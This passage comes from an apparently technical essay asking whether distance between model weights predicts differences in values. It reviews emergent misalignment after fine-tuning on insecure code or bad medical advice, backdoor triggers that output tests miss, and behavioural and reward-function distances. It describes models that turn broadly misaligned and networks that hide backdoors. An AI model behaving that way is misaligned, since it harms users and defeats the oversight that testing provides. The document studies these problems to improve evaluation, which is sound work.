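| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 93% |

The lowest rank produced the most misalignment, the opposite of what we would expect if rank measured the size of an update and larger updates changed values more. The models sometimes answered the questions with code, which would hide misaligned opinions, but the misalignment rate also fell steadily among prose answers as rank increased. Full fine-tuning produced almost no misalignment, averaging 0.3% over repeated training runs, compared with 3.4% for LoRA at rank 32.

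The table comes from one training run per rank, and the gap between 5.1% and 3.4% at rank 32 shows how much runs can vary, so differences between neighbouring ranks could be chance. The drop from about 83 misaligned answers at rank 1 to about 10 at rank 64 is less likely to be chance, but it did not appear in smaller models of the same family. In the models with 7 and 14 billion weights, the rate stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

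Drake and Eberstadt attribute the pattern to a difference in capacity between the two methods. They identify a direction in the model's activations that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones, and call it a persona. On their account, a low-rank update is too constrained to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so training instead strengthens the persona, which was already in the model and makes insecure code somewhat more likely. They argue that full fine-tuning can build the separate mechanism and leaves the persona unchanged.

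They tested this by pushing the activations towards the persona and measuring how the training loss changed. At the start of training, the loss on insecure code fell with a slope of −0.52, while pushing in a random direction had almost no effect. After full fine-tuning the slope was only −0.004, so strengthening the persona further would have barely reduced the loss. These results fit the explanation, but the slope for secure code at the start was −0.37, about 70% as steep, even though training on secure code produced almost no misalignment. The slopes alone would therefore not have predicted which dataset causes misalignment.

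The runs differed in more than rank. The LoRA variant they used multiplies the product of the thin matrices by α divided by the square root of the rank, where α is a constant. α was 64 in the rank-32 runs. If it was the same at every rank, the factor was 64 at rank 1 and only 8 at rank 64, so the rank-1 update may well have been the longest of the four.

Larger changes in activations also did not mean more misalignment. On a fixed set of test inputs, the model's average activations moved 88 units at rank 1, about 79 at rank 32 and 154 after full fine-tuning. The rank-1 update was therefore not especially small by this measure, and full fine-tuning, which moved activations furthest, produced the least misalignment. These distances cannot be converted into weight distances, because a large change in weights can leave activations almost unchanged.

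### Penalising distance from the starting weights

Drake and Eberstadt also tested whether the length of the update explains why full fine-tuning avoided broad misalignment on insecure code. Perhaps it could build a dedicated mechanism only because it was free to move far, and a shorter update would have to rely on the persona, as low-rank LoRA does. They repeated the full fine-tuning with an extra term in the training loss,

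λ·‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ₀ is the starting weight vector. The larger λ is, the more it costs to move away from the start.

| Penalty strength λ | Misaligned answers | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 9.9% | 59% |
| 0.0001 | 0.75% | 1.1% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 0.62% | 0% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 1.12% | 0% | 99% |

The penalty clearly affected training, since the model stopped writing insecure code, but broad misalignment stayed close to zero. The slight rise from 1 to 9 misaligned answers in 800 means little, because many more answers were coherent, which they had to be to count as misaligned, and fine-tuning on good medical advice gave a similar rate of 1%. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the structure of an update (how it is distributed over directions in the weights), rather than its length, explains the difference between full fine-tuning and LoRA.

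Two further results support them. Misalignment stayed at or below 0.75% at every checkpoint saved during full fine-tuning, so training did not first strengthen the persona and suppress it later. Keeping only the strongest few directions of the finished update makes it both shorter and lower in rank, but the activations still moved away from the persona, however few directions were kept.

The penalty test provides limited evidence. At the two highest settings, the model did not learn to write insecure code at all, and a model that learns almost nothing from harmful data would likely remain harmless. Only the λ = 0.0001 setting tests a restrained model that still learned a little of the skill. The test used one training run per setting and one model family. Also, λ sets the strength of the penalty and does not measure how far the weights moved.

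Drake and Eberstadt also acknowledge that the test could detect an increase in misalignment from the penalty but not a reduction, because full fine-tuning on insecure code produced almost no misalignment without it. A better test of M would penalise distance in a run that does cause misalignment and record how quickly the misalignment disappears as the update gets shorter.

### Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice

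Training on bad medical advice would suit that test because it misaligns the same model even under full fine-tuning. After Qwen2.5-32B was trained on 7,049 harmful answers to health questions, 22% of its answers to the eight unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 1% after training on good answers to matching questions. Full fine-tuning on risky financial advice led to 13.9% misaligned answers, and full fine-tuning on dangerous advice about extreme sports led to 6.4%.

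So low rank is not necessary for emergent misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only the strongest directions of the medical update, misalignment returned gradually as they added more, which suggests that the cause was spread over many directions. They propose that bad medical advice is already close to broad misalignment in the model's internal representation, so learning to give it makes the model broadly misaligned whatever the training method. In their account, insecure code is further away and causes broad misalignment only when the method is too constrained for the model to learn the task separately. However, their direct measurements of closeness barely distinguish the two datasets, so this remains a hypothesis.

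Other models do not follow the same pattern. Drake and Eberstadt note that OpenAI researchers did misalign GPT-4o by full fine-tuning on insecure code. In their own test of Gemma-2-27B, training raised the share of insecure code from about 10% to 21%, but misaligned answers rose only from 0.5% to 1.7%, which could be due to chance. Researchers therefore have to find the safe combination of data and method separately for each model.

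### From misalignment to a large M

The argument for a large M is that a few thousand examples move the weights only slightly and yet change values a great deal. By the definition of M, for any two systems

M ≥ (value distance) / (weight distance).

The argument does not need values to jump. For a given question, the probability of a misaligned answer is

Σ P(answer) · j(answer),

where j is 1 for answers that the judge counts as misaligned and 0 for the rest. Changing the weights changes P but not j, and P varies continuously with the weights. The rate therefore does too, even though the judge applies a sharp cut-off to each answer. (This assumes that the model samples its answers at random. If it always picks the most likely word, its answers can flip as abruptly as the toy network's decisions.) What matters for M is how steeply the rate rises, and that takes both a value distance and a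 weight distance to estimate.

Suppose the value distance is the difference in the rate of misaligned answers, and fine-tuning raises the rate from 0 to 20%. If the update has length 1, M is at least 0.2. If it has length 100, M could be as low as 0.002. With that M, a developer who knew that two models were 5 apart in weights could be sure that their rates differed by at most one percentage point. The same experiment could therefore be a serious problem for weight distance or hardly a problem, depending on the length of the update, which none of these studies gives.

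A ratio for the whole update is also only an average, and misalignment could rise much more steeply over part of the distance. Betley and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct every ten training steps and found that the log-probability of misaligned choices rose steadily after about step 40, with no sudden break. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared models trained on several narrow datasets, and in most cases misalignment grew smoothly as the training loss fell. Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to a sharp turn in the direction of a rank-1 adapter, but Rao and colleagues found no consistent link between such turns and behaviour. Misalignment seems to build up gradually during training, although neither steps nor loss measures weight distance.

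Comparing an update with its control is more informative. Drake and Eberstadt's figures imply that, at rank 32, training on insecure code moved average activations about 78 units and training on secure code moved them about 80. Over repeated runs, the insecure-code model gave 3.4% misaligned answers and the secure-code model about 0.1%. The two weight updates were probably about equally long too, since the same adapter was trained in the same way on equally many examples. If so, we can't tell from their length which model is misaligned. Sehanobish and Lovering likewise found that LoRA updates of similar length for maths had very different effects on a model's outputs.

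This is good evidence that the effect of an update depends heavily on its direction, and it makes a small gap between M and the lower constant m even less plausible. It doesn't provide an estimate of M. Estimating M for an open model would require little more than saving the weights while fine-tuning it on bad medical advice, measuring their distance from the original weights, and plotting the misalignment rate against that distance.

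### How reliable the misalignment rates are

A single percentage also makes the change in values, the other half of the ratio, look more certain than it is. Several 2026 studies show that the measured rate depends on things that have little to do with values.

The length of the training answers can affect whether misalignment returns after it has been removed. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again.

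The format of the training examples and test questions also affects how much misalignment appears. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote training examples without changing their content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into computer functions that return the same advice. Switching each dataset away from its original format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Betley and colleagues had found that asking for answers in the form of Python code at test time raised the misalignment rate of every insecure-code model, including some that had seemed unaffected.

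The judge adds further uncertainty. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judge models and slightly different cut-off rules, and the share of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also point out that many studies tell the judge in advance that the model may be harmful, which could bias its scores. Li and colleagues compared their judge's scores with human ratings of 200 answers and found a correlation of only about 0.6. Drake and Eberstadt's judge had a correlation of 0.98 with GPT-4o's scores, but two language models can share the same biases.

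Some of the apparent misalignment may be a loss of ability, since fine-tuning can make a model forget part of what it learned earlier. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but unusual data to see how much misalignment that alone would cause. Training on unpopular tastes in art and music produced 5.88% misalignment, and training on answers about bodily waste produced 4.52%. Zhang and colleagues found that training on the most upvoted answers from a chemistry forum caused some broad misalignment, though less than training on the most downvoted ones.

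If these baselines arose only because the harmless data made the models less competent, then several percentage points of the rates in other studies may be unrelated to values. If the harmless data instead made the models more malicious, then values are even easier to disturb than the original experiment suggested, and M may be larger.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets with LoRA at rank 32, and tested each for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They left out test questions from the same field as the training data, measured ability separately, and trained controls on harmless answers to the same prompts. The controls showed almost no increase in misbehaviour. Six of the eight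 models lost at most 1.7 percentage points of ability, and most of those six still misbehaved clearly more often after training on harmful data. Loss of ability therefore can't explain the whole effect, though it may explain part of it in the most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, which lost 6.7 points.

The same study found that the original experiment does not carry over well to these models. After training on insecure code, they averaged 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. Yet discrimination rose by 0.18 on a scale where 0 is its original rate and 1 is a rate of 100%, so the eight questions missed a real change. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, the largest difference in any one kind of misbehaviour was typically 0.28 on the same scale, four times what sampling noise would produce. A value distance based on the rate for the eight questions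 would be zero for these pairs.

The controls also do not always differ from the models trained on insecure code as clearly as they did for GPT-4o. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave between 1.8% and 8.0% misaligned answers, with no clear difference between models trained on insecure code and models trained on the same code with an educational purpose. The paper also cites work by Schreiber and Goldstein that largely failed to reproduce the effect in open models.

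The choice of judge and cut-off alone can change the rate about threefold, and the choice of model and dataset can determine whether there is a large effect or none. Emergent misalignment does happen, but a value for M estimated from one model and one set of questions would be of little use for predicting M with another model or set of questions.

### Changed values or an occasional role

If a model gives misaligned answers 5% of the time, its values may have changed, or it may have the same values as before and sometimes take on the role of a villain, a kind of character common in its training text. Even a perfect measurement of the rate would not show which explanation is right.

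Several findings support the second reading. Drake and Eberstadt detected the persona in the model before it had learned to follow instructions, so the fine-tuning did not create it. When they added the persona direction to the activations of a related model, without changing any weights, 2.8% of that model's answers were misaligned, compared with 1.1% for a random direction. Presenting the insecure code during training as a legitimate security exercise reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero. This makes sense if training teaches the model what sort of character it is playing, because writing flawed code for an exercise does not suggest malice.

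Li and colleagues argue that the misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data rather than a switch to an evil persona. They gave models trained on insecure code 2,000 ordinary user questions, and found that answers were more malicious when the question was closer to the training data, as measured in the original model's activations. Models that had only been instructed to act evil showed no such pattern on average.

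This is a good argument against a persona that is always present, but a weaker one against a role the model plays only occasionally. A model that has learned to play a villain when writing code might well do so more often when a question resembles a request for code, which would produce the same pattern.

The models' descriptions of themselves do little to show whether their values changed. According to slides by Betley and colleagues, GPT-4o trained on insecure code answered "No" when asked whether it was aligned with human values. A model with bad values might say this, but so might one that kept its old values and was playing a villain.

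One could argue that the distinction is unimportant because the harm is the same either way. If 1.3% of answers are misaligned, as at rank 64, and conversations are independent, the chance of at least one misaligned answer in 100 conversations is 1 − 0.987¹⁰⁰, or about 73%. A stable tendency to misbehave some of the time could also count as part of a system's values, just as a guard who accepts one bribe in twenty is corrupt.

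But this tendency may not be stable. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of the eight original questions, which hardly changes their meaning. The average maliciousness of the answers varied by 51 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. Betley and colleagues also describe the misbehaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, whereas values involve pursuing some outcomes over others.

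Testing whether a fine-tuned model pursues a goal would be more informative than collecting more answers to single questions. One could give the model a long task and check whether it works towards the same harmful outcome from one step to the next, and whether it persists when doing so has drawbacks. Gupta and colleagues similarly want claims about a model's goals to be supported by experiments that change the incentives and rule out simpler explanations such as role-play. They accept that a rate of misaligned answers is evidence about behaviour and can justify monitoring and further investigation before anyone knows the cause.

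The answer also affects M. The rank-1 model gave 10.4% misaligned answers. Suppose the original model gave none. The distance between the two models' weights is the same however their values are compared, but a value distance that averages over answers puts them 0.104 apart. One that measures only whether a model can be relied on never to recommend murder might put them 1 apart, and one that treats the villain as a role and compares the models' usual characters might put them close to 0.

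## Distances measured from behaviour instead of weights

The rate of misaligned answers is one crude way to compare what two models do. More general distances compare outputs across many inputs, or compare the goals behind the outputs. An output-based distance doesn't require matching neurons, because networks with the same outputs are at distance zero whatever their weights are. It also works for networks of different sizes, where weight distance is undefined.

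### Average difference in output

The simplest method is to give both networks the same inputs and average the squared difference between their outputs. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, define the distance between networks f and g by

‖f − g‖² = average over inputs x of |f(x) − g(x)|².

The outputs of the toy network and its altered version differ by 1.2x when x is positive and are equal otherwise. If the inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the mean squared difference is 0.24, and its square root is 0.49. If the inputs all lie between −1 and 0, both values are zero. The toy network and its swapped copy, which are 5.1 apart in weights, have a behavioural distance of zero on any inputs.

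The root mean squared difference between two networks' outputs is a pseudometric, since it can be zero between networks that differ only on inputs outside the chosen set. The mean squared difference is neither a metric nor a pseudometric, because it violates the triangle inequality. For three networks that always output 0, 1 and 2, it is 1 between neighbours but 4 between the first and the last.

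Benjamin and colleagues found that a few hundred examples usually estimate the distance to within a few percent. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, apply the same idea to 305 language models. They collect each model's answers to 600 prompts from six standard benchmarks, and use a separate model to turn each answer into a vector that reflects its meaning. The distance between two models is then the distance between their vectors. If C is the largest possible squared difference on one prompt, the chance that an average over t random prompts is off by ε or more is at most

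2·exp(−2tε²/C²).

For 600 prompts and an error of a tenth of C, this is about 1 in 80,000. The guarantee covers only the kind of prompt sampled, and questions about general knowledge and common sense probably reveal little about values.

### KL divergence

A language model outputs probabilities, so its outputs can also be compared by KL divergence. For distributions p and q over possible answers y,

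KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y)·log(p(y)/q(y)),

which developers average over a set of prompts. KL is neither a metric nor a pseudometric. Suppose three models refuse a certain request 10%, 30% and 50% of the time. KL from the 10% model to the 50% model is 0.37, but in the other direction it is 0.51. The two smaller steps, from 10% to 30% and from 30% to 50%, are 0.12 and 0.08. They add up to only 0.20, so the triangle inequality fails too.

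In a chain of AI systems, the total KL can therefore exceed the sum of the steps. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, avoids this problem. It is a metric on distributions, and a pseudometric on models when averaged over prompts. In the example, it is 0.2 for each step and 0.4 overall. Total variation is never more than √(KL/2), so a developer who measures KL at each step can convert each result and add them up to get an upper limit on the overall total variation, which is 0.44 here.

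The direction of KL matters most for rare behaviour. If the probability of a catastrophic answer rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, KL is 0.010 averaged over the old model's answers and 0.082 averaged over the new model's. The first figure is smaller because the old model almost never gives the catastrophic answer, so the average gives little weight to the change.

### From KL back to weights

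For a small weight update δ, KL can be written in terms of the weights. If p_θ is the original model's distribution,

KL = average of [log p_θ(y) − log p_θ₊δ(y)],

where y is sampled from the original model. Expanding this in powers of δ gives no first-order term, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and the average slope of their logarithm is therefore zero. What remains is

KL ≈ ½·δᵀFδ, where δᵀFδ = average of (δ·∇log p_θ(y))².

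For a parameter step δ and Fisher matrix F, δᵀFδ is the mean squared change in log-probability to first order. A step that leaves every output probability unchanged to first order adds nothing to this quantity, however long it is.

Suppose the toy system receives x = 1 and approves with probability 1/(1 + e^(−f)), where f is the network's output. The original system approves 27% of the time and the altered one 55%. At θ = (1, 2, 3, −1), the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is g = (2, 1, −1, 3), and the approximation becomes 0.098·(g·δ)². Three of the four independent directions in weight space are at right angles to g, so changes along them do not affect the approximation.

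| Step δ | Length | ½·δᵀFδ | True KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0.4), the alteration | 0.4 | 0.142 | 0.162 |
| (0.5, −1, 0, 0), in the direction of rescaling | 1.1 | 0 | 0.023 |
| (2, −3, −2, 3), swapping the neurons | 5.1 | 14.2 | 0 |

The approximation is reasonable for the alteration but fails badly for the swap, because F describes the network only near its starting weights and the swapped copy is far from them. It fails less badly for the rescaling in the middle row. The rescaled copies of a neuron lie on a curve, and a straight step that starts along the curve soon leaves it.

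With F held fixed, √(δᵀFδ) is a pseudometric, because it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality but is zero for some nonzero steps. But F changes from point to point, so the length of a step depends on which end F is computed at. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, avoid this by adding up the lengths of small steps along a path, using the local matrix at each point. Mathematicians call this a pulled-back metric, because it carries a distance between outputs back to the weights. They warn that here it is only a pseudometric, because two weight settings are at distance zero if a continuous path connects them without changing any prediction on the training data. Reordered copies of a network may have no such path between them, so their distance can be positive even though a direct comparison of outputs would give zero.

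Roy and colleagues also point out that two settings at distance zero can have different matrices. Changing the toy network's first neuron from (1, 2) to (100, 0.02) makes F's entry for its outgoing weight 10,000 times as large, because the same small change to that weight now has 100 times the effect on the output.

For a model with a billion weights, the Fisher matrix F has 10¹⁸ entries, so engineers often keep only the diagonal. This can undo the matrix's main advantage. In the toy network, the diagonal alone assigns a value of 0.197 to the step in the rescaling direction, more than the 0.142 it assigns to the change that reverses the output's sign.

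Benjamin and colleagues compared such a diagonal penalty, elastic weight consolidation, with a penalty on changes in the network's outputs. They trained a network on eight digit-recognition tasks in turn and stored 1,024 earlier examples to measure how far its outputs had moved. The output penalty preserved performance on the first task better than elastic weight consolidation did, but not as well as synaptic intelligence, another method that penalises weight changes.

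### How the two distances move during training

Benjamin and colleagues measured weight distance and function distance while training an image classifier on CIFAR-10. A given change in the weights usually produced a larger change in the outputs early in training than it did later. The ratio of function distance to weight distance fell and then settled at about the time the test error stopped improving, although both the weights and the outputs kept changing.

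For most of training, the further the weights moved between successive epochs, or passes through the data, the less the outputs tended to change. A developer who watched only these weight steps could therefore have concluded that the function was changing faster when it was changing more slowly. Distance from the starting point in weights had a clear positive relation to distance from the starting point in outputs, but the slope of that relation also changed over time.

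Three networks started from different random weights. Their weights were far apart at the start and kept diverging, but their functions began almost the same, followed nearly the same path early in training, and diverged only later.

The networks were small, and two common training techniques, batch normalisation and weight decay, affected some of the trends. But even without either technique, the ratio between weight distance and function distance changed over a single training run, where no reordering of neurons could confuse the comparison.

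### Predicting what fine-tuning damages

Shenfeld and colleagues tested which distance best predicted forgetting in the experiment where a network fine-tuned on digits got worse at recognising clothing. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve explains. Forward KL averages over the original model's outputs, and reverse KL averages over the fine-tuned model's.

| Measure of change | R² |
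|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Output probabilities, L2 | 0.56 |
| Activations, L2 | 0.55 |
| Weights, L1 | 0.34 |

Measuring outputs does not guarantee a good predictor, since the L2 distance between output probabilities did no better than two of the weight measures. The low score for Fisher weighting is surprising because a Fisher-weighted distance should approximate KL divergence. The updates may have been too large for this local approximation to hold. Fisher-weighted norms also often use only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which could make the approximation less accurate.

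The researchers measured KL on the new task, digits, but it predicted how much the network forgot about clothing. To test whether lowering KL reduces forgetting, they chose among several equally correct ways of labelling the digits and trained a network on the one that kept KL lowest. This network forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning, which in turn forgot less than one trained by ordinary fine-tuning. KL predicted forgetting less well in language models, with an R² of 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in their estimates.

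The rule has at least one exception. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The final model had a larger KL from the original than the fine-tuned model did, but kept more of the original's abilities. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads that the original had relied on for the science task, compared with 52% for the fine-tuned model. Much of this overlap would be expected by chance. The original circuit contained about half of all heads, and random sets as large as the two models' circuits would have included about 51% and 46% of it.

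Forgetting is only a proxy for value change here, since a model can acquire bad aims without losing any skills. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* comes closer to testing values.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) uses the Fisher matrix to find the weight directions to which a model's safe behaviour is most sensitive, and calculates how much of a fine-tuning update lies in them (the overlap). Across seven datasets, a larger overlap was associated with a larger rise in a harmfulness score. Under full fine-tuning, the overlap separated the dangerous datasets from the safe ones. This suggests that weight changes are more informative when they are measured along directions chosen for their effect on behaviour, though seven datasets is a small sample and harmful answers are only evidence of bad values.

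### Distances between reward functions

Two systems can behave identically in every situation so far and still have different preferences. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. A user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, while an agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. Both choose A when it is available, but if A becomes unavailable, the agent picks C, the user's least favourite.

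Comparing reward functions would show the difference in advance. A reward function assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each step in which an agent in state s takes action a and arrives in state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the expected total reward, with rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay.

Euclidean distance fails for reward functions in the same two ways as for weights. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying every reward by 1,000 moves a reward function far from the original without changing which policies it favours. Conversely, a reward function with very small rewards is close to its negative, but the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

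Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC, ignores two kinds of difference:

- Positive scaling multiplies the value of every policy by the same number, so their order stays the same.
- Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where Φ is any function of the state. An agent might get a bonus for approaching a goal and lose it again on moving away. Over a long run the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which no policy can affect.

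STARC, a family of distances by Skalse and colleagues, also ignores changes that move reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average. For a fair coin flip, a reward of 2 for heads and 0 for tails is then equivalent to a reward of 1 for either. EPIC cannot ignore such changes in general, because it has to be computable without the probability of each result.

Both methods put each reward function into a standard form, remove its scale and measure the distance between the results. In the example, if the user values A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, and the agent values them at 2, 0 and 1, subtracting the average gives (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0). Dividing each vector by its length, √2, puts them 1 apart, and halving that gives a distance of 0.5. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a STARC distance of this kind.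 According to the paper, a distance near 0 means almost the same ranking of policies, one near 1 means almost the opposite, and almost all pairs of reward functions are roughly at right angles. Two vectors of length 1 at right angles are √2 apart, so the halved distance is about 0.71. The agent that had behaved perfectly is therefore closer to the user than a typical reward function would be, but still far from sharing the user's preferences.

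EPIC and STARC are pseudometrics because they give distance zero to reward functions that differ only in ways the measures ignore. For STARC, Skalse and colleagues prove that the worst loss from following the wrong reward function, as a share of the possible range, lies between two positive multiples of the distance. These multiples play the roles of m and M, and weight distance has no such bounds. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and the STARC distance depends on how the environment responds to actions.

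EPIC gives only an upper limit on the loss, and that limit can be very loose. With 32 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and every reward equal to 1 or −1, the general limit for uniformly sampled steps is about 1.3 million times the EPIC distance. No policy can lose more than 40 in that setting, so the limit is informative only when the distance is below about 0.00003. In practice, EPIC tracks actual loss much better than this worst case suggests. Across 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in environments of this size, its correlation with actual loss was 0.78, and STARC's was 0.86.

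Estimating the distances is harder in larger environments. In a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward function with a version that differed only by shaping. The true distance was zero, but their estimate was 0.90. Their estimate for the exact opposite reward was 1.71, so the ranking was correct despite the large error. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that EPIC evaluates learned reward functions on steps unlike those in their training data, where the functions may be inaccurate.

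For an AI system's own values, obtaining the reward function is the harder problem. Nobody can read one directly out of a language model, and the reward used in training may differ from what the model ended up pursuing. Gleave and colleagues note that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Those functions may differ in situations nobody has tested.

### Triggers that ordinary inputs miss

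Betley and colleagues trained models that misbehaved only after a trigger word. Comparing outputs would reveal little wrong with these models unless the test prompts happened to contain that word. A trigger can also arise by accident. The same researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to continue number sequences, using data from a model that had been told to be evil. The resulting model gave the most misaligned answers when questions had the same format as the training data.

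Suppose a trigger phrase appears in one prompt in a million and makes a model's answers entirely different. The average total variation distance from a clean model is then one in a million, and a test with 600 random prompts has a 0.06% chance of including the phrase. The sampling guarantee of Wu and colleagues still holds, because the average difference is tiny. Using the largest difference instead of the average would count the trigger in full, but nobody can search every prompt, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens.

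Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, tried to avoid sampling altogether. They trained an image classifier on photographed digits, then trained it further so that a small black diamond in the corner made it output "9". The diamond had this effect 96% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary test images was 81%. They compared copies of the network saved before and after the change. The table shows how much more similar copies from the same period were than copies from different periods.

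| Measure of similarity | Gap between periods |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |
| Cosine similarity of the weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" only | 0.43 |

Comparing outputs worked best, but only with images that contained the trigger, and a developer would not normally know the trigger. Tensor similarity is calculated from the weights without any data. It requires networks that use multiplication in place of functions such as ReLU, so that the output is a polynomial in the input. Two polynomials are the same function only if their coefficients match, so comparing coefficients is unaffected by weight differences that are due only to the symmetries.

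The method also uses the fact that two different polynomials cannot agree throughout a region of inputs, whereas two different relu networks can, as the toy network and its altered version do for every x at or below zero. Tensor similarity equals 1 only if the two functions are the same up to a positive factor. Below 1, the score still depends on a choice of inputs, because it equals a comparison of outputs averaged over random noise. A trigger that has little effect on the outputs for noise inputs could lower the score only slightly. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say that current networks do not seem to allow a measure that is independent of data, unaffected by symmetries and practical to compute.

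### Same behaviour, different reaction to training

Even a perfect comparison of present outputs would leave out how a system reacts to further training. The rescaled copies of a single neuron had identical outputs before a training step and very different ones after it. This matters for the argument about successive systems, since training is one way to produce the next generation.

Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, measured the responses of small transformers learning modular addition, where "response" means a network's reaction to a disturbance in training, not its answers. Truong tripled the weight decay for 200 steps, restored it, and compared the test loss at step 500 with that of an undisturbed copy. The effect was a reliable property of each saved network, since differences between networks made up 93% of the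 relevant variance and random variation between repeated continuations made up the rest.

Truong then calculated 15 summary statistics of each network's weights, activations and gradients. Within a training run, these statistics helped predict how a saved network would react. Truong next used them to look for networks from different runs that would react alike. They improved the matches by 16.1%, but 30% of placebo versions, with the relevant part of the statistics shuffled between runs, did at least as well. The statistics therefore contained information about a network's reaction but did not provide a usable distance between networks.

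The test covered one small architecture on one task and could reliably detect only signals at least about eight times as strong as the one it measured, so it does not prove that no such distance exists. But if training makes two systems that behaved alike behave differently, it cannot be a contraction in behavioural distance.

### What the weights contain and what a distance keeps

A defender of weight distance could point out that, given the architecture and the code that runs it, the weights determine how a model responds to every prompt, including those with hidden triggers that tests miss. In the black diamond experiment, even plain cosine similarity of the weights changed more than the outputs on ordinary images did, although some of that change may have come from ordinary training.

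But a distance reduces billions of numbers to one and discards nearly all of this information. Moving the toy network's last weight from −1 to −1.4 makes it refuse positive inputs more firmly, while moving it to −0.6 makes it approve them. Both changes have length 0.4. From the length alone, a developer can tell that something changed, but not whether it was a trigger, a preference or a harmless rounding error. The reply is a good reason to examine the weights, but not to rely on the distance between them.

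Weight distance provides more assurance than any set of tests in one case, when it is exactly zero and the surrounding code is the same. The two models then have the same triggers and untested dispositions. A developer can therefore confirm that a deployed model is an exact copy of one they have already examined, but this does not help with a successor whose weights have changed.

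## What the direction of a weight difference and a shared origin reveal

The two changes to the toy network's last weight, one towards refusing and one towards approving, are equally long but point in opposite directions (cosine similarity −1), so we can tell them apart by direction but not by length. The strongest case for learning about values from weight differences is based partly on directions like these and partly on the discovery that models with a common starting point can pass traits to each other through data that seem unrelated to the trait.

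### Adding and subtracting fine-tunings

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, turned such directions into a tool. A task vector is what fine-tuning on a task adds to the weights,

τ = θ_tuned − θ_pretrained.

Subtracting a task vector τ from a model makes it worse at that task, and adding several can improve it on several tasks at once. If cat photos are to cat drawings as dog photos are to dog drawings, then adding τ(cat drawings) − τ(cat photos) + τ(dog photos) can also make a model better at dog drawings without training on them.

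These sums depend on a shared starting point. Adding (0, 0, 0, 0.4) to the toy network makes it approve positive inputs. Its swapped copy, (3, −1, 1, 2), computes the same function, but adding the same vector to it gives (3, −1, 1, 2.4). For positive x, this network outputs 2.4x − 3x = −0.6x, so it still refuses. A direction found in one network is therefore useful only in models that descend from the same weights, unless someone first matches the neurons.

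### Contrastive weight steering

A single task vector mixes the behaviour of interest with everything else in the fine-tuning data, such as its topic and format. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, cancel much of this by subtracting two fine-tunings with opposite behaviours. They use a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, to make a model answer simple questions with a trait such as sycophancy, and then with its opposite. They fine-tune one copy on each set of answers, leaving out the system prompt, and compute

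w = θ₊ − θ₋.

If two fine-tunings start from the same weights θ₀ and make the same irrelevant change c, and the trait adds t to one and −t to the other, then the difference between the resulting weights is w = (θ₀ + c + t) − (θ₀ + c − t) = 2t. Real fine-tunings are not exact opposites, so the irrelevant changes cancel only partly. Adding a multiple of w to a model's weights should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken it.

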